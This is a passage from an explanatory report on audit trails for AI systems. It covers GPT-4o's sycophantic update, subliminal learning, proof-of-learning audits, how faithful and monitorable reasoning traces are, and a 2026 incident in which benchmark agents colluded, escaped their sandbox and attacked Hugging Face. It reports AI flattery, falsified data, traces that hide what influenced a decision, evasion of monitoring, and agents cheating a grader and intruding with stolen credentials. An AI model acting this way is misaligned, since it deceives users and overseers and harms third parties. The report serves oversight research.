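| Honest answer | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

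If clicks have a weight of *w* and the primary signal has a weight of 1 − *w*, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3*w*, so the flattering answer wins once *w* exceeds one third. Suppose *w* starts at zero and two developers each propose a change that adds 0.2 to it. If they test their changes separately, the honest answer wins both times. When the company combines the changes, *w* reaches 0.4 and the flattering answer wins. In this example, a record of the combined weights would reveal the danger only to someone who already knew how each signal rated flattery.

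### The decision to release

OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, as did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, these users preferred the version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day.

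OpenAI also had expert testers talk to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. The Khaleej Times reprint describes a clearer warning from the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

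Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but nobody reported it as a formal finding. An investigator would need the dated messages and the release approval to establish what the decision-makers had been told.

OpenAI wrote that it released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and that this was "the wrong call". The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that management approved the release to prioritise engagement. Neither account names the person who approved it.

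OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained, VentureBeat reported, that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation) to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

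### The test nobody had included

OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. The company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of its release process.

OpenAI had never taken the missing measurement, so there was no result to recover. When it later lost entries from its customers' audit log, it could try to reconstruct them because the events had taken place. The good test results were consistent even with a model that flattered everyone.

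The A/B test may have recorded users' preferences accurately, but it did not show whether users preferred an answer because it was useful or because it flattered them. OpenAI acknowledged that it had lacked the right signals to show the difference.

Some evidence of a problem had come from outside testing. In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). Because the emails came before the April update, they suggest that an earlier version already had a related problem, though nobody could estimate from them how common it was among ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users.

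OpenAI's explanation of the cause is also tentative. It called this an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Its engineers could test this by training versions with different combinations of the changes and measuring the flattery in each. The three changes OpenAI named would require eight versions, and ten changes would require 1,024, because each additional change doubles the number of combinations. Neither public account reports such an experiment. Without one, the training records can establish what went into the update but not which changes caused the flattery.

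### Learning to love owls from numbers

With GPT-4o, anyone who read the list of reward signals could at least have guessed that rewarding clicks would encourage flattery. In other cases, developers could read every item in the training data and find nothing suspicious. Alex Cloud and colleagues described such an effect, which they called subliminal learning, in a 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in 2026. In subliminal learning, one model picks up a trait from another model's outputs, even though the outputs have no visible connection with the trait.

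van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment with models that anyone can download, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. It has five steps:

1. The experimenters make a "teacher" by instructing the model to love something, such as owls.
2. They show it short sequences of numbers and ask it to continue them with up to ten more, each between 0 and 999. It produces 30,000 continuations.
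3. They discard badly formatted outputs, including any that contain words, and keep 10,000.
4. They take a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", and train it on these numbers without the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student that learned from the numbers of a teacher with no such instruction.

The experimenters also tried actors and politicians. The control version of Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for the student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured him.

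To test whether the training data revealed the preference, van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's number sequences from ordinary ones. Given one sequence of each kind, it would pick the right one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A person reading the numbers would have had almost no chance of detecting the preference. A better detector might succeed, though. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in eight further tasks and reports a method that identified and prevented the transfer without harming task performance.

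### When the effect disappears

Subliminal learning is far from universal. In the same experiments, Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral, showed almost no effect. With Qwen, students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. Chess moves transmitted preferences less strongly than numbers did.

The effect also depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied student models trained with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. A setting called the rank controls how many are added. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about its preferences. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank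 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all of the original weights instead, the effect disappeared.

The effect also largely disappeared when Nief and colleagues changed the system prompt between training and testing. Without the system prompt from its training, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers. They also cite an experiment in which the effect vanished when training skipped the points in the data where the student's prediction differed from the teacher's.

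Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. Their experiments support this for the models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its customer training service works, so it is unclear whether LoRA explains those results.

The teacher and student must apparently also start from the same model, since Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to transfer traits between different models. However, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites later work in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, did carry a trait between models with different designs. A company therefore shouldn't assume that another developer's model is a safe source of training data just because its own model is different.

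### Traits in a judge's scores

Cloud's student models learned from another model's text, whereas the new signal in the GPT-4o update consisted of ratings of the model's own answers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether ratings can also carry a hidden trait. Their student models wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, which a judge model scored. Kim and Choi gave each judge a favourite animal and compared students whose judges had different favourites.

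Kim and Choi ran the experiment in 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals. Two combinations failed a preliminary check. In 17 of the other 46, the student's preference moved towards its own judge's animal, by a statistical standard that should let through about 5% false findings. The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several combinations the student's actual answers hardly changed. When they removed the difference between the two judges' scores, the transfer stopped.

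They also tried judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and report that some of these undesirable tendencies appeared in the students' answers. The effect is weaker than the enthusiasm for Trump in Qwen's answers, but training language models this way is very common.

### Why a readable data log is not enough

A data log records what developers gave the model, but what the model learns also depends on its initial weights and the training method. Training on the same kind of number sequences passed on a preference for wolves at one LoRA rank and hardly at all at another. A reviewer with a complete and unaltered log could not have predicted this by reading the sequences.

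A record of where the data came from would be more useful. If the log recorded that the sequences came from a copy of Qwen with an instruction to love wolves, a reviewer would have a good reason to test the student for the same preference. Similarly, a record of rewards should include the judge's version and instructions as well as its scores.

Even with this, the reviewer may not know which test to run. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a different trait more strongly than the one its teacher had. A teacher told to love emerald green could shift its student's preferences more towards some other colour. The reviewer would therefore have to test for a wide range of traits, and could still miss one nobody had thought of.

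### Proof-of-learning

These arguments all assume that the training records are true. An outsider might suspect that a developer had left out an embarrassing data source or invented the record after training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to check such records. The method was mainly meant to help developers prove that they had trained a model that someone else might have stolen, and to check training work sent to other computers, but an auditor could use the same idea.

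During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the settings, a list of the data used in each step and digital signatures of that data. The auditor picks a checkpoint, repeats the next few steps with the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Each step follows a rule of this form:

new numbers = old numbers − learning rate × gradient.

The gradient describes how the model's error would change if each number increased slightly. For a toy model with one number, *x*, and an error of (*x* − 3)², the gradient is 2(*x* − 3). If *x* is 5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the gradient is 4 and the new number is 5 − 0.1 × 4 = 4.6. The step passes if the developer's log has 4.6 and fails if it has 4.2.

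An auditor who repeats training has to accept small differences from the original, because computer chips introduce slight random variations that add up over many steps. In one experiment with a small image classifier, Jia and colleagues measured these differences as a share of the distance between two independently trained models. The difference was about 0.1% after one repeated step and about 96% after they repeated the whole training run, so the repeated model was nearly as far from the original as an independently trained one. An auditor therefore has to check short stretches between checkpoints.

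Repeating every stretch would cost as much as the original training. Jia and colleagues suggest checking only the largest changes in each pass through the data, because a faked history is likely to contain sudden jumps. The saving depends on how many checkpoints the developer keeps. Their image classifiers trained for 200 passes of 390 steps each. The table shows what the same schedule would require for a language model with 10 billion internal numbers, at 20 gigabytes per checkpoint and 2 cents per gigabyte per month, if the auditor checked one stretch in each pass:

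| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Monthly storage cost | Share of training repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | 200 | 4 terabytes | $80 | 100% |
| 39 | 2,000 | 40 terabytes | $800 | 10% |
| 1 | 78,000 | 1,560 terabytes | $31,200 | 0.26% |

Storage is affordable in the middle row, but if training cost $50 million, the check would cost about $5 million. The check in the last row needs far less computing but leaves more than 99% of the steps unchecked. The auditor also needs access to the data and the model, which a company may want to keep secret.

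### Weaker guarantees than claimed

Jia and colleagues argued that faking a proof would take at least as much computing as honest training. A year later, several of them helped to show that this was wrong. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) produced false records that passed the check using much less computing.

If the auditor sets the tolerance for random variation too low, honest developers fail, and if she sets it too high, a dishonest developer can hide false steps. Nobody understands the variation well enough to choose a limit that reliably separates the two. A dishonest developer can also hide false steps among those the auditor doesn't check. And nobody has proved that someone who already has the finished model can't construct a plausible training history for it with little computation. Fang and colleagues conclude that a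 provably secure version will require a better theory of how training works.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a proof-of-training-data as any procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider of which data produced a model. In one of their methods, the developer commits to a random seed before training, and so can't choose a convenient one afterwards. Another relies on a model doing unusually well, for a while, on examples it has just learned from. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the data the developer claims to have just used, the claim is doubtful. In their experiments, these checks caught every attack then known from research on proof-of-learning, but they might not catch a new one.

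An auditor using Jia and colleagues' proof-of-learning can repeat selected stretches of training, so *PoTS* (2025) overstates the difficulty when it calls the method impractical for large language models because it requires full retraining. The table shows, however, that repeating only selected stretches saves work only if there are many checkpoints. The alternative in *PoTS* is meant to catch a developer who secretly adds data that makes the model misbehave when a hidden trigger appears in its input. It checks a step three times faster than training performs it, so checking every step would still take about a third of the original training time.

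Even a perfect proof of how a model was trained would establish only that the developer followed the declared process. An auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks exactly as described, and the model would have been just as sycophantic. An auditor could also confirm that a student model was trained only on 10,000 number sequences without discovering that it had picked up a preference for owls.

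### Rollback, comparison and responsibility

Training records can be useful even to someone who doesn't know what a model has learned. OpenAI could remove the update before establishing which change had caused the flattery because it had a saved version from before the problem and enough information to identify it. Without that version, it would have had to rely on the system prompt or train a replacement. OpenAI finished the rollback about five days after the first users received the update, and spent most of that time noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

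The rollback was less successful at fixing sycophancy. The Decoder reports that OpenAI returned to the March version of ChatGPT, which had sycophancy problems of its own. Restoring a saved version is safe only if someone has tested it for the problem in question, and OpenAI was just then adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

Once a company has such a test, it can run it on old checkpoints to find when the behaviour began. If a trait appears during training and then stays, engineers can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that can't contain the change and repeat. With 2,000 checkpoints, they would need about 11 tests. They could then examine the data and rewards from the short stretch in which the trait appeared. This would work for a love of owls as well as for flattery, but only if someone had already noticed the trait.

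Outside researchers had much less to compare. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It also admitted that its release notes did not contain enough information, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain the known limitations of each one.

OpenAI accepted responsibility as a company for misjudging the evidence. It also promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch and to let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when A/B tests look good. If it records these approvals with names and objections, as Ojewale and colleagues recommend, an investigator could later see who had read the testers' concerns and why they went ahead. The public accounts of the April release contain neither the approvers' names nor the testers' full comments, so outsiders can't tell whether managers overruled a clear warning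 about flattery or received only a vague complaint about tone.

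## Reasoning traces as a record of why a model decided

To find out why a company released a model, an investigator can look for the approval and the objections recorded with it. The decision record for the removed war-film picture gave a score but no reason for it. Suppose the social network now uses a reasoning model, which writes a reasoning trace before it decides. The trace might include the sentence "The soldier in the foreground is bleeding, so clause 2 applies," which looks like the missing reason.

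A reasoning trace gives the reason for a decision only if it is faithful, meaning that it includes the factors that changed the answer. Suppose the model had also received a note that this user had broken the rules before, and took the picture down when it would have left it up without the note. A trace that mentions only the bleeding soldier is then unfaithful, even if the soldier is bleeding and clause 2 covers the picture.

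Reading one trace carefully may not reveal that the stated reasoning differs from the model's actual reasons for its decision. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild is not Always Faithful* reports that when researchers asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X, a model sometimes argued plausibly for "yes" both times. Either trace alone could have been an honest mistake, so the bias was visible only when the two were compared.

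### The hint experiment

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested the faithfulness of reasoning traces by asking a model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. One such hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. They then counted how often the trace mentioned the hint in cases where the hint had changed the model's answer.

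In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions, and the experimenters repeat each one with a hint pointing to an answer it didn't choose. The model switches to the hinted answer on 24 questions, and the hint appears in its traces for 9 of those. The faithfulness rate is 9/24, or 37.5%. The rate excludes the other 76 questions because the model didn't switch to the hinted answer on them.

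Models usually choose words partly at random, so a few of the 24 switches might have happened without the hint. Suppose the experimenters ask all 100 questions again without a hint, and the model switches to the same answers on 2 of them. The hint then explains about 22 of the 24 switches. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) corrects a similar measure by dividing the raw rate by the share of cases that the planted change explains. Here that gives 37.5% ÷ (22/24), or about 41%.

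*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found that, when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it used them more but mentioned them in its reasoning traces less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models that anyone can download, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. One kind, which only reordered the options, rarely had any effect. The other five changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Young used two methods to judge whether the traces acknowledged them:

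| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a phrase search and a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
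| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Two methods judged the same traces, but the professor hint ranks second to last by one and first by the other. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether each trace relied on the hint. The other used a phrase search to accept any trace with wording such as "the professor believes", and sent only the remaining traces to a panel. Much of the gap probably comes from traces that mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows what counted as an acknowledgement.

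The rates also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Size explained little of this, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for words that referred to the hint. On average, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's downloadable model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. A word search is a crude measure, but a company that stored only the answers would have lost most of these mentions.

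### Why an incomplete trace can still be useful

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), by about 40 researchers from several AI companies and research institutes, argues that reasoning traces are valuable even though they are incomplete. Most language models write text one piece at a time and can perform only a limited number of successive calculation steps for each piece. If a task needs a longer chain of steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. According to the paper, planning a sabotage without getting caught is probably such a task, so at least part of the plan should appear in the trace.

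Models also tend to reason in writing when they don't have to. Developers often reward only the final result, so a trace can contain things that training has taught the model to leave out of its answers. In this respect, a trace is like Navinder Sarao's emails to his programmers, which were good evidence because he wrote them to get the job done. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that monitoring traces would probably have caught its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face if the monitoring had been running.

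On this view, the hint experiment tests for faithfulness where there is least reason to expect it, because a model can take in "the answer is A" without writing anything. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint is not enough to make a trace unfaithful, since a model's internal computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step account. The objection is reasonable if the question is whether the written steps contributed to the answer, but it is less help to a user whose picture was removed because of a note that the trace never mentions.

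METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It used 131 hints, some of which a model could decipher only by reasoning in writing. METR attached them to maths problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint. In 21,272 runs with hints that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the hint.

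This standard is looser than Chen's. If the clue is that the answer equals 7 + 8 × 2, a trace that works out the sum passes even if the model claims it saw the sum in a dream. An auditor could tell from this trace how the model got its answer, but would be misled about where the sum came from. When METR required the trace to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful, even with difficult clues.

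METR also gave another model the traces and answers, without the clues, and asked it to pick out the runs that had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of them and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It did almost as well on clues that needed no written reasoning, so a trace can show that a model used a clue without being a faithful record of its reasoning.

These rates are impressive, but most flags would still be false alarms if violations were rare. If 1,000 runs in a million broke a rule, a monitor with METR's rates would catch 993 of them but also flag about 38,000 runs that broke no rule, so only about one flag in 39 would be correct. The rates might also differ outside the experiment, because METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues.

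The same pattern appears in newer models. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models on up to 60 questions each. All of them followed simple hints without mentioning them, and did so more often than chance would explain. The excess ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was highest for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With hints that required calculation, it was at most 5 points. Most models had to write out their working to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did not. As models improve, fewer tasks may force them to reason in writing.

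### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its traces. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's technical report on the model's safety, describes a "substantial" decrease in what monitors can learn from the traces.

To measure this, OpenAI had Astra perform tasks while a monitor model answered questions about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a planted hint had influenced it. The monitor saw only the trace, only the actions and answers, or everything. Most of the tests came from an earlier OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, which found that monitors do better with traces than with actions alone. This was also true of Astra, but its traces were less informative than Sol's at most trace lengths.

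Most of the decline occurred because Astra wrote shorter traces, and sometimes none. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, much of the gap disappeared. It persisted in some tests, including one on health questions that involved a patient's opinion. In that test, the planted change shifted Astra's answers while the traces gave what looked like independent reasons. However, Astra's final answers cited the planted information more often than Sol's did. Young's models showed that a company should keep the traces as well as the answers, and this result is a reason not to rely on the traces alone.

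According to the safety overview, its findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. This caveat applies to the evidence that Astra can deceive monitors, but not to the health test and similar tests, which contained no such instruction. OpenAI also reports that Astra follows safety restrictions more often than Sol does, and that the company has seen no sign of Astra hiding reasoning in unrelated text.

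The most worrying result for Korbak and colleagues' argument is that Astra can complete many more tasks than earlier models without writing a reasoning trace. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. Without a reasoning trace, a monitor can check only the model's actions, which often don't show whether poor work was deliberate.

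Davies and Bearman compared what the leading developers disclose. Google DeepMind says its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is harder to monitor than earlier ones, although its traces remain readable and informative. Anthropic's reports consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though the trend is improving. Nobody can rank the three companies from these statements, because each uses its own tests. Davies and Bearman recommend several kinds of test for every model. Tests that use hints can show that a model made up a justification for an answer it had already chosen, but other tests are needed to show whether the written steps contributed to the answer.

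Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to publish such measurements and to weigh them when deciding whether to release a model. TNW (2026), a technology news site, pointed out that people on both sides of the dispute over Astra had signed that paper. OpenAI published its results and released the model.

### How training can spoil the record

A trace is informative partly because developers have not trained the model to make it look good. If they reward traces for being short, polite or free of alarming content, the model may learn to write such traces without behaving any better. Korbak and colleagues warn that training can also affect traces indirectly. For example, training a model to give reassuring answers may change its traces, since the same weights produce both.

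OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's traces. It found that during training Astra became better able to control what it writes in them, and it is still investigating why. Training records should therefore include whether any reward depended on the model's traces, so that a reviewer who finds a clean trace knows whether the developer trained the model to produce clean traces.

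If companies had to show users every trace for the sake of accountability, they would also have a strong incentive to train away anything embarrassing. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend publishing the traces. Davies and Bearman propose giving the raw traces to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and government evaluators. This would reduce the incentive but probably not remove it, because companies also care what regulators think.

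Many companies show users a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the original. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary may leave out hesitation and self-correction and add claims that the original does not support. An audit trail should indicate whether it contains the original trace or a summary.

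Even a raw trace needs a competent reader. Li and colleagues gave a panel of three AI models computer code, another model's analysis of the code's security, and the reference answer. The panel matched the human experts' verdict on 42% of the analyses, while calling every analysis correct would have matched it on 53%. In one case, all three panel members accepted the other model's false claim that certain characters in a text would make a program write past the end of its allotted memory. A reviewer of the war-film decision could similarly accept a fluent argument about clause 2 without noticing that the clause exempts fiction.

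### Asking the model afterwards

If a company has not kept the trace, it can ask the model why it removed the picture, but the answer is much weaker evidence. The model writes this explanation after the decision, so the explanation can't have contributed to the decision, whereas a trace might have. The model usually has only the text of the conversation, and a person who read the same text could write an equally plausible account. If the company asks a newer version of the model, the explanation comes from a model that didn't make the decision.

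A model may also stick to an earlier falsehood. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. According to the system card, it sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction when a person asked follow-up questions.

A reasoning trace differs less from a later explanation if the answer is already fixed when the model starts writing the trace. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that unfaithful traces are a systematic problem and compares them with how people rationalise their own choices. Either kind of text can suggest a cause of the decision, which an investigator can then test.

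### Changing one input and running the model again

A company can run a model again, whereas nobody can repeat the flight of Air India 171 to find out what moved the fuel switches. In a controlled rerun, the investigator changes one input, keeps everything else the same and compares the results. In the hint experiment, the experimenters choose which input to change. After a disputed decision, the investigator has to choose it, and the trace is a good place to look for candidates. She should also test inputs that the trace doesn't mention, such as the note about the user's past violations.

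Suppose she runs the model 200 times with the note and 200 times without it, and it removes the picture 180 times with the note and 50 times without. The note clearly makes removal more likely. She would expect about 50 of the 180 removals even without the note, so the note made the difference in at least 130 of them, or 72%. She can't be certain that the note made the difference in the original run, but this is much better evidence than a trace that attributes the removal to the bleeding soldier.

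The investigator also needs to check whether an unrelated change would have altered the model's decision too. Li and colleagues ran this kind of check when they altered a pattern of activity inside a model that was analysing code for security flaws. Two unaltered runs had produced identical text in every case, so random variation could not explain the results. Altering the pattern changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, but altering randomly chosen patterns changed it in 5 to 11. Without that comparison, the pattern's effect would have looked much larger than it was. In the war-film case, the investigator could run a similar check by replacing the note with an irrelevant one of the same length.

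Changing one input at a time can miss a cause. If the picture shows both blood and a body on the ground, and either is enough for removal, the model will remove the picture whichever one she edits out, and she might wrongly conclude that neither matters. She would have to edit out both. A rerun also doesn't show how the model used the note, or whether the platform's rules allowed it to consider past violations.

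This works only if the company logged the exact model version and can still run it. Young's result for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the 39% that Chen and colleagues had reported. His hints were more explicit and his judge was more lenient, but he also suspects that the model offered under that name had changed. OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may also come from later versions than the ones it launched.

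The log also has to include the settings, such as how much reasoning the company allowed. At medium effort, Astra wrote much shorter traces than Sol, so a rerun at another setting could produce a different trace and perhaps a different decision. The context is just as important, including the system prompt, anything the model remembered about the user, and every document it received. If the log omits the note about past violations, the investigator will run the model without it, see the picture stay up most of the time, and not know why.

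Agents are harder to rerun because they act on things outside the model. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want companies to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used, and to give them to investigators on request. In their example, an agent fails to fix a software bug because the surrounding program did not show it all the error messages. An investigator who gave the agent the full messages would be testing a different situation. She can instead give it the recorded outputs of its tools, but only until it departs from the original run, because the log contains no reply to a command the agent did not give the first time.

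## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: reconstructing what agents did from their logs

Investigators of a July 2026 incident could not rerun the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They had to work out from logs how roughly 1,200 AI agents came to cooperate without permission, and how roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence, and some was on public websites.

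### From a test to an attack

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a flag, which is secret data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off so the results would reflect the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

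Some of the 898 tasks were apparently impossible, since 198 of them have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July they began leaving messages for one another in a service OpenAI had provided for installing software. They also reached the internet through that service, found login credentials other people had exposed there, and used them against Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they entered parts of its production systems and copied private data.

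*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

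### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had recognised the intruder as an AI agent system but did not know which model the system used. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual activity linked to an ExploitGym run. OpenAI's staff saw no connection with Hugging Face at first. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with an intrusion into its own systems (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

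The shared credentials could have been a coincidence, because the agents had found some of their Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where an unrelated intruder could have found them too. But Hugging Face had also found the same outside storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Together, these matches were hard to explain as coincidence, and OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

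Hugging Face could not have identified the attacker with certainty from the server name alone, because someone who had broken into OpenAI could have left the same trace. OpenAI's transcripts recorded its agents' attack as it happened, but apparently nobody read them in time.

### What each set of records could show

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The agents had run many of their commands on an outside code sandbox, a computer set up for running untrusted programs, which belonged to a cloud company's customer. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox while it was stopping the attack. Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, which Hugging Face corroborated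 with logs from its own servers. The figure counts only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the real total may be higher.

Wijk and colleagues worked from two sets of records that OpenAI held. The first was a copy of the agents' main message board, with 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files, and reassembling them left the investigators with about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full reasoning traces.

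| Record | Held by | Good evidence of | Weak on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs from the outside sandbox, compared with server logs | Hugging Face | Which commands ran and which data the agents reached | Why the agents attacked, and which model they ran on |
| About 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI | What each agent read, tried and gave as its reasons | Exact times, and the full effect on Hugging Face |
| Message board | OpenAI | How agents shared discoveries and divided the work | Anything the agents did not write there |

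The difference between the records matters most for establishing the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues identified a different main motive from the agents' reasoning traces and messages. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how this grader worked. OpenAI was not running such a check, and the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

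Wijk and colleagues' explanation of the attack fits the evidence better than OpenAI's, which is still that the agents were trying to steal solutions. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and an impossible task has no solution to steal. Wijk and colleagues rely partly on reasoning traces, which can leave out a model's real reasons, but the orders that agents sent one another also support their explanation.

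Hugging Face was in a better position to assess the damage. It concluded that the agents had accessed only five datasets of customer content, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. An investigator could not have established this from incomplete transcripts, because the agents might have opened another dataset during a gap. Hugging Face's conclusion also depends on how complete its own server logs are.

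### Looking for missing transcripts

OpenAI selected the transcripts, so the investigators had to find out what the selection had missed. The first set contained about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. An estimate from that set of how many of the board's users had joined the attack would have been too high. After the investigators pointed out the limitations of their data, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts found by searching for the board's address. Some of these were already in the first set.

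To test completeness, Wijk and colleagues randomly chose 100 messages from the board, excluding files, and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one, a method auditors would call tracing. They concluded from the results that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts had captured only a bit over 90% of it.

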